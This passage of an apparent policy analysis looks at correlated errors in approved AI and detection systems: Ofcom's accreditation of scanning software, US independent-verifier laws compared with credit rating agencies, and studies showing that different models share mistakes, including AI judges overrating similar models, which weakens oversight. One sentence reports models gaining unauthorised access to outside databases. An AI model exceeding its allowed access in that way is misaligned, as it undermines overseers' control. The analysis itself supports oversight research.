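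The marks measure the quality of the evidence, so a score of 80 for performance metrics does not mean the product finds 80% of illegal images. The draft requires developers to test the false positive rate, the share of legal content the software wrongly flags, but sets no maximum. Even a low rate can cause many mistakes, because nearly everything people share is legal. If a service carries 100 million images, 1,000 of them illegal, and the software catches 95% of the illegal images but also flags 0.1% of the legal ones, it will flag 950 illegal images and about 100,000 legal ones.

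Developers who have never had access to the data behind their product can ask Ofcom to leave out up to three objectives, including the one on bias, if they have a good reason for lacking the evidence. This is sensible because the law severely restricts who may hold abuse images, but it means some products would pass with less scrutiny.

None of the 16 objectives addresses how similar a product is to others. Two developers could each score 90 with software that misses the same images, and no one could tell from the scores.

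### An audit instead of a test

In December 2024 Ofcom proposed this audit with a possible second stage, in which Ofcom or an outside assessor would test the products. In May 2026 it recommended the audit alone, partly because of the cost. PUBLIC estimated that an audit-only scheme would cost £233,000 to £1.8 million in its first year and £146,000 to £628,000 in later years when it assessed products. With testing, the first year would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million and those later years £340,000 to £1.1 million. Much of the extra money would go on secure computers and test data, which Ofcom could obtain only through the few organisations that may lawfully hold abuse images.

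Ofcom also feared that a test would deter developers from applying and leave it with fewer products to choose from. Some developers had told PUBLIC that an outdated or badly chosen set of test images would produce misleading scores.

The test was meant to check each product's accuracy, but it would have used the same images for every product of the same type, so Ofcom could also have counted the illegal images that two products both missed. Two products that each miss 500 of 10,000 illegal images would share about 25 misses if their errors were independent, and all 500 if the products were identical. Under the audit, each developer can use different images, so Ofcom cannot count shared misses.

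In its consultation response, Videntifier suggested that developers of matching software report results on named databases or a standard test set. Ofcom replied that it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run such tests honestly. That is true, but the same problem applies to the results developers will now submit from tests on data they choose themselves. If Ofcom doubts developers' honesty, it has a reason to run the tests itself.

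PUBLIC estimated the extra cost of testing at £1.5 million to £5 million up to the fourth year of the scheme. This seems modest for checking software that might scan millions of people's private messages. The test's effect on the number of products is a stronger argument against it than the cost.

### How many products there might be

PUBLIC's summary predicts 40 to 80 applicants in each round, but its detailed tables give 42 to 61 in the first round and 32 to 54 in the fourth year. The estimates start from 106 companies with suitable technology and enough staff to apply, which excludes firms with fewer than ten employees. PUBLIC based its estimate of the share that would apply on interviews with a few companies, so the figures are rough.

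PUBLIC assumed that 10% of applicants would pass, partly because one version of the proposed test would have set its pass mark by ranking the products against each other. That would have left four to eight accredited products to cover both terrorism and child abuse, in images, video and text. Some categories might have had one approved product or none.

The audit does not rank products, so more of them should pass, although Ofcom accepts that none may. By dropping the test, Ofcom probably made the approved list longer but gave up its best way to find out whether the products on it differ.

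One respondent warned of an accidental oligopoly that would raise prices and lock platforms into one supplier. Ofcom answered that, where appropriate, a notice would let the platform choose between suitable products. That choice should help with prices, but it reduces shared errors only if platforms choose products that fail in different ways.

Ofcom also rejected a suggestion that might have preserved more variety in detection systems. Cyacomb, which makes detection software, argued that Ofcom could accredit a method, such as matching images against a database, so that any platform's own version would qualify. Ofcom thinks the Act requires it to accredit individual products, and that approving a method would not show that each version was accurate. The accuracy concern is fair, but large platforms have mostly built their own systems, and each would need separate accreditation to count under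 a notice.

The list may influence companies that never receive a notice. Ofcom says that accreditation is not an endorsement, but it must report publicly on accredited technology every year. Potential applicants told PUBLIC that their interest depended on commercial benefits, such as credibility and an advantage in winning contracts. If accreditation brings those benefits, a platform that wants to avoid a notice will have a good reason to buy from the list.

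Accreditation could also delay the repair of a shared fault. PUBLIC describes an option under which Ofcom would accredit a specific version of a product. A significantly updated version would have to be accredited again before Ofcom could require it, while the old version's accreditation stayed valid. After a developer fixed a serious flaw, the flawed version could therefore be the only one accredited. In May, Ofcom had not yet decided how to treat updates.

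### The databases behind the products

Many detection products convert an image into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and look for a match in a database of fingerprints from known illegal images, as Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* explains. These products do not judge what the image shows. Few organisations may lawfully hold abuse images, so few can compile such a database. Products from different developers therefore probably rely on many of the same databases, although neither Ofcom nor PUBLIC counted how many products do.

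If someone adds a legal image to a shared database by mistake, every product that uses the database will flag that image. One respondent told Ofcom about multiple cases of misclassified material in outside databases, including the database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. Ofcom withheld the respondent's name and gave no figures, so it is hard to say how common such mistakes are.

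Infineon's faulty software library caused a similar problem because separately certified products contained it. Ofcom's accreditation would cover the product but not the database it uses. Videntifier asked Ofcom to accredit high-quality databases as well. Ofcom declined, saying it would consider false positives in a database when deciding on a notice, and that a notice could require a company to use a specific database. Requiring the best database would probably reduce errors, but any that remained would affect every company under such a notice.

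Splitting up the databases would be a poor solution. Each would contain fewer known images, so an image that one platform had identified could continue to circulate on others. A shared database also allows a single correction to fix an error everywhere, provided that somebody notices it. Checking new entries and investigating complaints should therefore do more good. A notice can require a company to let users challenge the removal of their content, which would help to find bad entries.

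AI classifiers, which judge the image itself, can recognise material that is not in any database. Different classifiers may still share errors, because training data is scarce for the same legal reasons and models from different developers often make the same mistakes. But a classifier and a database fail in different ways, so a platform that used both would have some protection if one failed, much as Estonia's identity cards had a second method of encryption.

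### Child protection and encryption

The case for the power is that abuse images also circulate in private messages, which the codes of practice cannot cover. Ofcom cites children's right not to suffer such abuse and the privacy of victims whose images are shared. The children's charity NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse images from the internet, wanted accreditation to become a respected public certificate, to give developers more reason to improve their tools.

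The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime, thought that testing products on the same real abuse images could build trust in the results. It also wanted Ofcom to coordinate with regulators abroad that accredit the same technology, because companies prefer not to use different systems in different regions. Coordination would make adoption easier, but an error in the accredited technology could then affect more countries.

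Ofcom received more than 800 responses to its consultation, 782 of them from a campaign by the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation, in support of end-to-end encryption. This encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. The social media company X argued that software cannot look for specific content in such messages without compromising the encryption. Ofcom has not ruled out accrediting any type of technology, and says it will consider privacy when it knows which service a notice would affect. That may be the right time to judge whether a notice is proportionate, but by then a developer may have spent a lot of money on a product that no encrypted service can safely use.

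Chayn, a charity that supports survivors of abuse, warned that notices could create serious new security risks for users. These risks would be greater if several encrypted services had to build in the same scanner.

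## Licensed AI verifiers in the United States and the rating-agency comparison

Ofcom will approve detection products and can then order a company to use one. The American laws on AI assessment passed in 2026 instead deal with private organisations that examine AI systems, and they do not order any bank, hospital or court to check its decisions with AI. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, therefore resembles a rating agency more than approved software. If an IVO's tests miss a defect, that defect can go undetected in every model it assesses and reach every institution that uses one of them.

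### Who appoints, who pays and what is compulsory

California's governor signed two of these laws on 9 September, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. SB 813 creates IVO status, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Illinois had already required audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The table also includes the main federal bill, which is not law.

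| Measure | Who designates the verifier | Who chooses and pays it | What is compulsory | Legal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency, which must set criteria by 2028 | The assessed company may do both | Nothing | An audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register with the same agency | Usually the audited company | From 2029, registration for anyone who sells audits of controls needed to comply with state law | None |
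| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | The developer | A yearly audit of large frontier developers from 2028 | None beyond avoiding penalties |
| Connecticut pilot | The consumer protection department, up to five | Typically the developer | Apparently nothing | Some help in court |
| Virginia SB 384 | Nobody yet | Undecided | A state study of the idea | None |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | The federal government | The developer | Audits of the largest frontier developers | None beyond meeting the duty |

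SB 813 changed so much that descriptions of it from different months contradict each other. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions. Under the first version to cover AI, the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The next version reduced this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Later versions dropped the presumption. As recently as June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill would have had a new state commission write two levels of safety standard, the higher for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum.

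The final law creates neither a commission nor a liability shield. Audits are voluntary, and one that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. An IVO may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee must not depend on the result.

AB 1405 is stricter about auditors' conduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not examine their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the client, had a material role in the matter during the previous 12 months. They must also describe what they could not assess. But the audit report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

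The audit that Illinois requires mainly checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass by following it. *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the developer publishes a redacted report and that the state has no explicit right to see the full one. Illinois keeps no list of approved auditors, so a developer that needs an auditor there in 2028 may well pick one designated by California, which will have a list but does not require audits.

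Connecticut's AI law passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, according to The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter. Weil (2026) explains in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the law's IVO pilot would help certified companies in court without fully protecting them. Virginia has only directed officials to study whether an IVO scheme is feasible.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. It grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act.

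### How an assessment could become a condition of use

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI system that reads scans. Its insurer could charge more, or refuse cover, if no IVO has assessed the system. Its lawyers might also prefer an assessed system, since an audit is evidence in the hospital's favour if a patient sues. A public hospital might have to follow purchasing rules. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that governments write audits into those rules, with the strongest requirements in fields such as health and defence. California already requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias, so also requiring an IVO's report would be a small step.

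A later law could go further and limit payment to services that use assessed systems. The hospital would still be free not to use AI. The scheme would become a full certified-AI mandate only if another rule required the hospital to check its scans with AI.

Credit ratings acquired legal force in much the same way after the Comptroller's 1936 ruling. SB 813 has the state declare that it does not endorse any AI system, but that disclaimer would do little to stop another authority from citing California's list. An official list is also easier to cite than several rating manuals.

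### The argument for competing private regulators

The case for licensed verifiers starts from two weaknesses in ordinary regulation, which Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call a technical deficit and a democratic deficit. Legislators cannot turn a goal such as safety into technical requirements as fast as AI changes. Industry bodies can, but their standards also settle questions of value, such as how much risk the public should bear, and voters have no control over them. (Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.)

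In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators devise ways to achieve it and apply for licences. Every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on leniency, because a regulator that fails to achieve the government's outcome can lose its licence. The government then watches perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator has a reason to expose rivals that cheat.

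Hadfield and Clark want competition among regulators mainly because it attracts money and talent to regulating AI. Competition could also make errors less correlated. In their example of facial recognition, three regulators inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's results, and a seventh uses panels of people, similar to juries. A flaw in the method of inspecting training data would affect only the companies that chose one of the first three regulators.

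Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer that joins a private body and obtains its certification is protected from all tort liability (claims for damages) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The body can withdraw that protection if the developer breaks its rules. Ball wants several such bodies so that they can try different methods, and would prefer one federal scheme to a patchwork of state ones.

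Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Companies would opt in to earn what Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls a trusted signal and legal clarity. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts that competition among IVOs will drive "a race to the top" in the quality of tests. But Fathom also treats the choice between a single IVO and a market of them as an open question.

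Hadfield and Clark's model and Fathom's both need the government to define what counts as safe enough. Fathom criticises OpenAI's proposal for federal law because a federal body would set only the audit method, not the level of safety a developer must reach. The same criticism applies to the states, which have begun to create verifiers without setting the safety outcomes that were meant to keep those verifiers accountable. SB 813 lost its safety standards before it passed, and Illinois measures each developer against the developer's own framework.

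### What the proponents concluded about rating agencies

Clark and Hadfield made the comparison with rating agencies themselves in an earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They called the agencies' failure "a cautionary tale" and drew three lessons from it. First, private regulators need strong supervision from a well-funded, independent government agency, because otherwise they may compete only by lowering their standards. Second, the government should protect competition, if necessary by limiting market shares, since Moody's and S&P dominated ratings. Third, the government must be able to carry out its threats, because so many rules relied on ratings that nobody believed regulators would withdraw a rating agency's status.

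The lessons about supervision and credible threats fit the history well, but the lesson about competition is more doubtful. Clark and Hadfield's evidence includes S&P, which recovered from damage to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. In the 1990s, most of the smaller agencies also gave higher ratings than the two leaders. More competition would probably have given issuers more lenient agencies to choose from. Clark and Hadfield can answer that competition is safe once the government measures outcomes properly, but safety would then depend almost entirely on the quality of that measurement.

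Governments also neglect this kind of supervision. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 drew attention to the aviation regulator's practice of letting manufacturers' staff certify their own aircraft. Clark and Hadfield cite an official finding that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 of these employees, had reviewed the work of nine in a year. Their more hopeful example is an international programme for medical devices, in which manufacturers choose and pay an approved auditor and officials observe some of the audits. Participation rose from 222 to 2,711 manufacturers in under two years. This growth shows that manufacturers found the programme convenient, but Clark and Hadfield acknowledged that it was too early to judge whether it worked.

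### Insurers as verifiers

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks supervision cannot fix the IVO model. An IVO that depends on developers for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and developers can look for a lenient one. A liability shield makes this worse, because developers then concentrate on whatever earns the shield and neglect other ways to reduce risk. To revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, the government would need the expertise to second-guess them, and its lack of that expertise was the reason for using private verifiers.

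Defenders of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products although manufacturers pay for the tests. Weil replies that when the laboratory began in 1894, it was backed by fire insurers, who lost money if it was wrong. Manufacturers pay today, but the customers who buy their products are usually the people a faulty one would hurt, so those customers demand serious tests. Much of the harm from frontier AI, however, would fall on people who never bought it.

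Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent, but it would not have to judge any model. Insurers would assess the developer, set a premium and attach conditions to the policy. A new training run or the release of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) would trigger a fresh assessment. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give them a reason to be transparent.

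An insurer has less reason to estimate losses accurately when they exceed what it could pay. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. A premium that reflected the risk would be about $100 million. An insurer with $1 billion of capital cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 million, and competition will push the premium towards the lower figure.

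Weil accepts that in an extreme catastrophe, insurers have no more at stake than a paid auditor. The proposal would require insurers to disclose their assessments and bear liability for false ones, and would keep public oversight of the largest risks. The government could also make all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, or cover part of the cost itself. Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security, reduce the extreme risks too. This is plausible for model theft, but less clearly true of a failure nobody has seen before.

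The 2008 crisis also shows a weakness in this alternative. AIG, an insurer, had a great deal to lose from wrong ratings, yet it lost tens of billions of dollars on CDOs. The risk of a rare disaster is easy to underprice because a firm that does so earns good profits for years before the disaster happens.

Insurance would also do little to make the tests more varied. Weil expects insurers to hire the same specialists that an IVO would, or to contract out to evaluators. Insurers would have a better reason to want accurate tests, but several could easily rely on the same test. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball and Weil, think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they recommend no payment model because there is too little evidence.

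### Where the comparison holds

The closest parallel with rating agencies is that the assessed party pays. California's ban on fees that depend on the result is an improvement on the market for CDO ratings, where dropping an agency that objected cost a bank little. But the ban does not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier the following year. Assigning verifiers at random would prevent this, but none of the state laws provides for it.

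The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends having issuers pay for ratings, arguing that this gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It adds that even among the mortgage securities and CDOs of 2008, lower-rated bonds defaulted more often over ten years. That pattern is evidence that the ratings contained information, but it does not show that they were set at the right level, because inflating every rating by the same amount would leave the bonds in the same order.

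Developers may have more power over verifiers than issuers had over rating agencies. Moody's rated thousands of issuers and could lose most of its clients individually with little effect on its income. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and a verifier with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left. Hadfield and Clark concede that a market with only two or three developers could hardly sustain competing regulators.

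The comparison is weakest at present on legal force. Credit ratings determined which bonds a bank could buy and how much capital an insurer needed, whereas an assessment in California is one piece of evidence in a lawsuit. In the model by Opp and colleagues, an agency stops investigating only when the legal advantage of a high rating is large enough, and SB 813 probably keeps that advantage small. The bill's early version, which made a certificate a defence to liability, would have made the advantage much larger, as would a payment rule that named IVOs. The danger of a regulatory licence therefore depends mostly on future laws.

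Connecticut allows up to five approved bodies and SB 813 sets no limit, while three rating agencies were on the SEC's list in 2003. But AI evaluators tend to specialise. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that Apollo Research mainly tests whether models deceive people and that SecureBio assesses biological risks. If a state approved five bodies with different specialities, only one might be qualified to judge each type of risk, and its mistakes would affect every developer.

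Feedback on ordinary failures should arrive faster than it did for mortgage bonds, because millions of people use the models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, says that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A verifier that had cleared such a model would soon hear about the incident. But the models change constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

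Catastrophic risks are hard to regulate by outcomes because there may be no feedback until it is too late. A government can count car accidents, but it cannot license a verifier by counting the biological attacks its clients' models have assisted, because the aim is to keep that number at zero. In Hadfield and Clark's example of biological weapons, an expert group would decide whether a verifier's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe. This is sensible, but it is a judgement about methods, and a mistake by that one group could affect every verifier it licenses.

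Verifiers would probably share tests and staff as well. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known groups, has between 21 and 50 employees. Its founder used to work at OpenAI, and Hadfield and Clark hope more specialists will leave developers to start verification businesses. Developers are the most likely source of expertise, but people who learned to test models at the same few companies may overlook the same things.

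Evaluators currently differ considerably in how they define dangers and score results. This prevents outsiders from comparing the findings, which Brundage and colleagues treat as a weakness, but it also makes it less likely that everyone misses the same defect. Eight evaluation groups formed a forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards, and both Californian laws also encourage common standards. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and SB 813 requires the state to align its criteria with existing ones for consistency.

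Common standards would be less risky if the tests were reliable. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. Verifiers may also increasingly use AI to run and grade their tests, and those that use the same model will tend to share its mistakes.

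Even verifiers with different tests and staff would depend on the developer for access to the model. Most can only send it questions and study its answers, often for a few weeks or less. They rarely see the training data or the model's internal workings. If the developer withholds the same information from every verifier, hiring a second one will not reveal it.

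## Experiments on whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

Approving several AI verifiers or products guards against correlated failure only if they make different mistakes. Engineers relied on a similar assumption in the 1980s, when they hoped to make aircraft and nuclear reactors safer by running independently written programs side by side and comparing their answers.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

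In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed.

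According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software research blog, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 127 times if the programs had failed independently. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. Four of the students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not after a computer has rounded the numbers. The same faults appeared in programs from both universities, so common teaching does not explain them. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem might be harder for everybody.

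Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers later accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements. The original paper covered only one problem, and it concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to 23 AI models, run through five coding agents, and asked each model for the program in three languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the million tests.

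| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Joint failures expected by chance | about 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The AI programs' lower ratio of observed to expected joint failures is poor evidence that they were more independent. Among programs in the same language, Ron and colleagues calculated that joint failures were between 17 and 155 times the expected number, while Shape of Code's calculation gives at least seven times.

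The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. This check requires the smallest circle that contains the points, but many of the AI programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Of 158 pairs of failing programs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

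Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. Average failures fell from 387 per million tests to 131. Their figures imply that independent programs would have averaged about 0.3, so voting achieved roughly two-thirds of the gain expected under independence. Even this overstates the benefit of voting, because about four-fifths of the improvement came from outvoting the worst program, which failed mostly on inputs that every other program handled correctly. Voting removed only about a quarter of the other failures.

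Voting helped less in a broader test. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages. They counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. On average, single programs were correct 88% of the time, and majority votes among five programs were correct 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. No combination of models did better than the best model alone.

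Using different prompts made almost no difference, which is discouraging for any plan to have institutions share one approved model and get variety by configuring it differently. The exact percentages depend on which problems and programs were included, because Nogueira and colleagues left out very easy and very hard problems and discarded programs that failed three basic tests.

In each experiment, all the programs for a given problem followed the same specification. Certified products will also share a specification, because their developers build them to meet one published standard. An ambiguous sentence in that standard could therefore cause the same mistake in every product, even if the products use different models. Ron and colleagues traced a few failures to unclear wording about angles. Knight and Leveson, who had revised their specification after an earlier trial, did not attribute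 the failures in their experiment to it.

### When two models are both wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models that both missed a question had chosen the same wrong option.

On the first leaderboard, Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the second, run by the AI company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 harder questions, most of them with ten options. There, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

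These figures matter when several systems vote on an answer, because a majority cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. They matter less for the many regulated decisions with only two outcomes, such as whether to approve a loan, because two systems that are both wrong must have given the same answer. The risk then depends on how often both are wrong, which these figures don't measure.

When two models both answered a question wrongly, they were more likely to agree if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more. Among models with unrelated names, the closest match was between a Google model and one from the company Writer. The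 two gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that they were related. An authority that approved both might have assumed that they were independent systems.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable. Their measure allows for the fact that two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right:

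(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For questions with k options and two models with accuracies a and b, chance agreement is approximately

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

Two models that each answer 80% of ten-option questions correctly would agree on about 64% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, the measure is 0.44. It would be 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also counts near misses.)

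The models plausibly converge because developers train them on much the same text. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically how shared data can produce shared errors. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an unusual condition and several developers use the same 1,000 records. There is a 37% chance that the records include no such patient, in which case every model may misjudge the condition. Retraining on the same records would not help. With 5,000 records, the chance of including no such patient falls below 1%.

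Another part of the convergence may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two strong models that both give the correct answer will appear to have made the same mistake. As models improve, questions with wrong keys become a larger share of those they seem to miss.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in their programming problems, where the stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. They suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weak models have in common. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because agreeing on a wrong option is different from failing the same test. But given both results, it is unsafe to assume that better models always fail more alike.

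Better models can still fail together less often even if their errors become more correlated. Suppose two systems each err in 20% of cases, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. Both are wrong in 8.8% of cases. If improvement cuts each error rate to 5% but raises the correlation to 0.6, both are wrong in 3.1% of cases. However, the second system becomes less useful as a check on the first, because the share of the first system's errors that it avoids falls from 56% to 38%.

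Results from a test in law were similar to those of the programming studies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

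Models can miss the same question without giving the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 older models all missed the same 160 questions. They all gave the same wrong answer to some of these questions, but on others their answers varied about as widely as random guesses would.

### Applicants whom every model rejects

Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models from five companies to rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They used the ratings to simulate a group of employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers all used one model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none.

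Using different models therefore gave many people a second chance, but far fewer than independent choices would have. Random ranking is not a sensible target, though, because every employer should turn down an applicant who cannot do the job. The simulation measures how much the models agreed about applicants, and some of that agreement was presumably correct.

### Models that judge other models

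When two models make the same errors, each is also less useful for checking the other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions across 14 subjects, without showing the judges the correct answers. One judge, the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from a larger Meta model. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small model scored 41% and the Meta model scored 51%.

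Every judge gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled its own, including models outside its family. The average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84, partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It was generally weaker for larger judges.

This can happen without favouritism, because a judge that has to rely on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers as the marking key for others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

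Shared mistakes are a direct problem for AI verifiers that use models to grade their tests. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that IEEE 1012, an established standard for software verification, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation. A verifier and a developer can meet all three conditions and still use the same base model. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a verifier misses the developer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted by somebody else. A verifier that misses 20% of the developer's flaws and 10% of the planted ones is twice as likely to miss this developer's mistakes as other people's.

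### Trading and forecasting

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether AI traders depart from the obvious trade in the same way. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and recorded how much each model bought or sold. They then subtracted the part of each trade that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and measured how strongly the remainders were correlated in each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation would be zero if the models traded independently.

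Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, and this held for both general measures of ability that the researchers used. Coming from the same company had no clear effect, and capable models from different companies were more alike than weak models from the same company. About half of the variance in a single model's unexplained trading would remain no matter how many such models traded together.

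The finding about capability agrees with Kim's and Goel's. The finding about companies is weaker, because at most about three of the 21 pairs shared a company, too few to detect a moderate effect. Most of the models were small or medium-sized, but if the result holds for stronger ones, a rule that only requires systems from different suppliers will reduce shared mistakes less than it seems to.

In a second experiment, AI agents traded in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The price followed the true value more closely as the number of AI agents increased. The researchers then gave every agent commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. The price in markets with only AI agents was then five to seven times further from the true value than in markets with only random traders. Each simulation used a single model, so the experiment does not show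 whether a mixture of models would have done better. But false information that reaches every institution could mislead different models too, and an approved list cannot prevent that.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, such as whether an event would happen by a certain date. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise added.

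That conclusion is too strong. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the outcome is the same for every model. If two people who know nothing each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for questions that turn out yes half the time, their errors will have a correlation of 0.75, although their forecasts are unrelated. Real forecasts contain information, so the right baseline for the models is neither 0.75 nor zero. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters, but those figures may not be comparable. Kim's CV ratings have a milder version of the shared-outcome problem, because an odd judgement by the human who set the benchmark counts as an error by every model.

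Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models later produced. But they were also moving towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro detected no influence from the models.

This is weak evidence of safety. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models and free to ignore them, so they had little reason to defer. A clerk who must record a reason for overriding an approved system has more reason to defer to it.

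In a small sample, Spiro found that human forecasters showed a similar pattern of bias across topics before ChatGPT existed. If the models learned their biases from human writing, a human reviewer may share some of them.

### What counts as agreeing by chance

The most serious challenge to these measurements is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that the amount of correlation a researcher finds depends on what the researcher expects independent models to do. Nikhil Garg co-authored both this paper and Kim's study.

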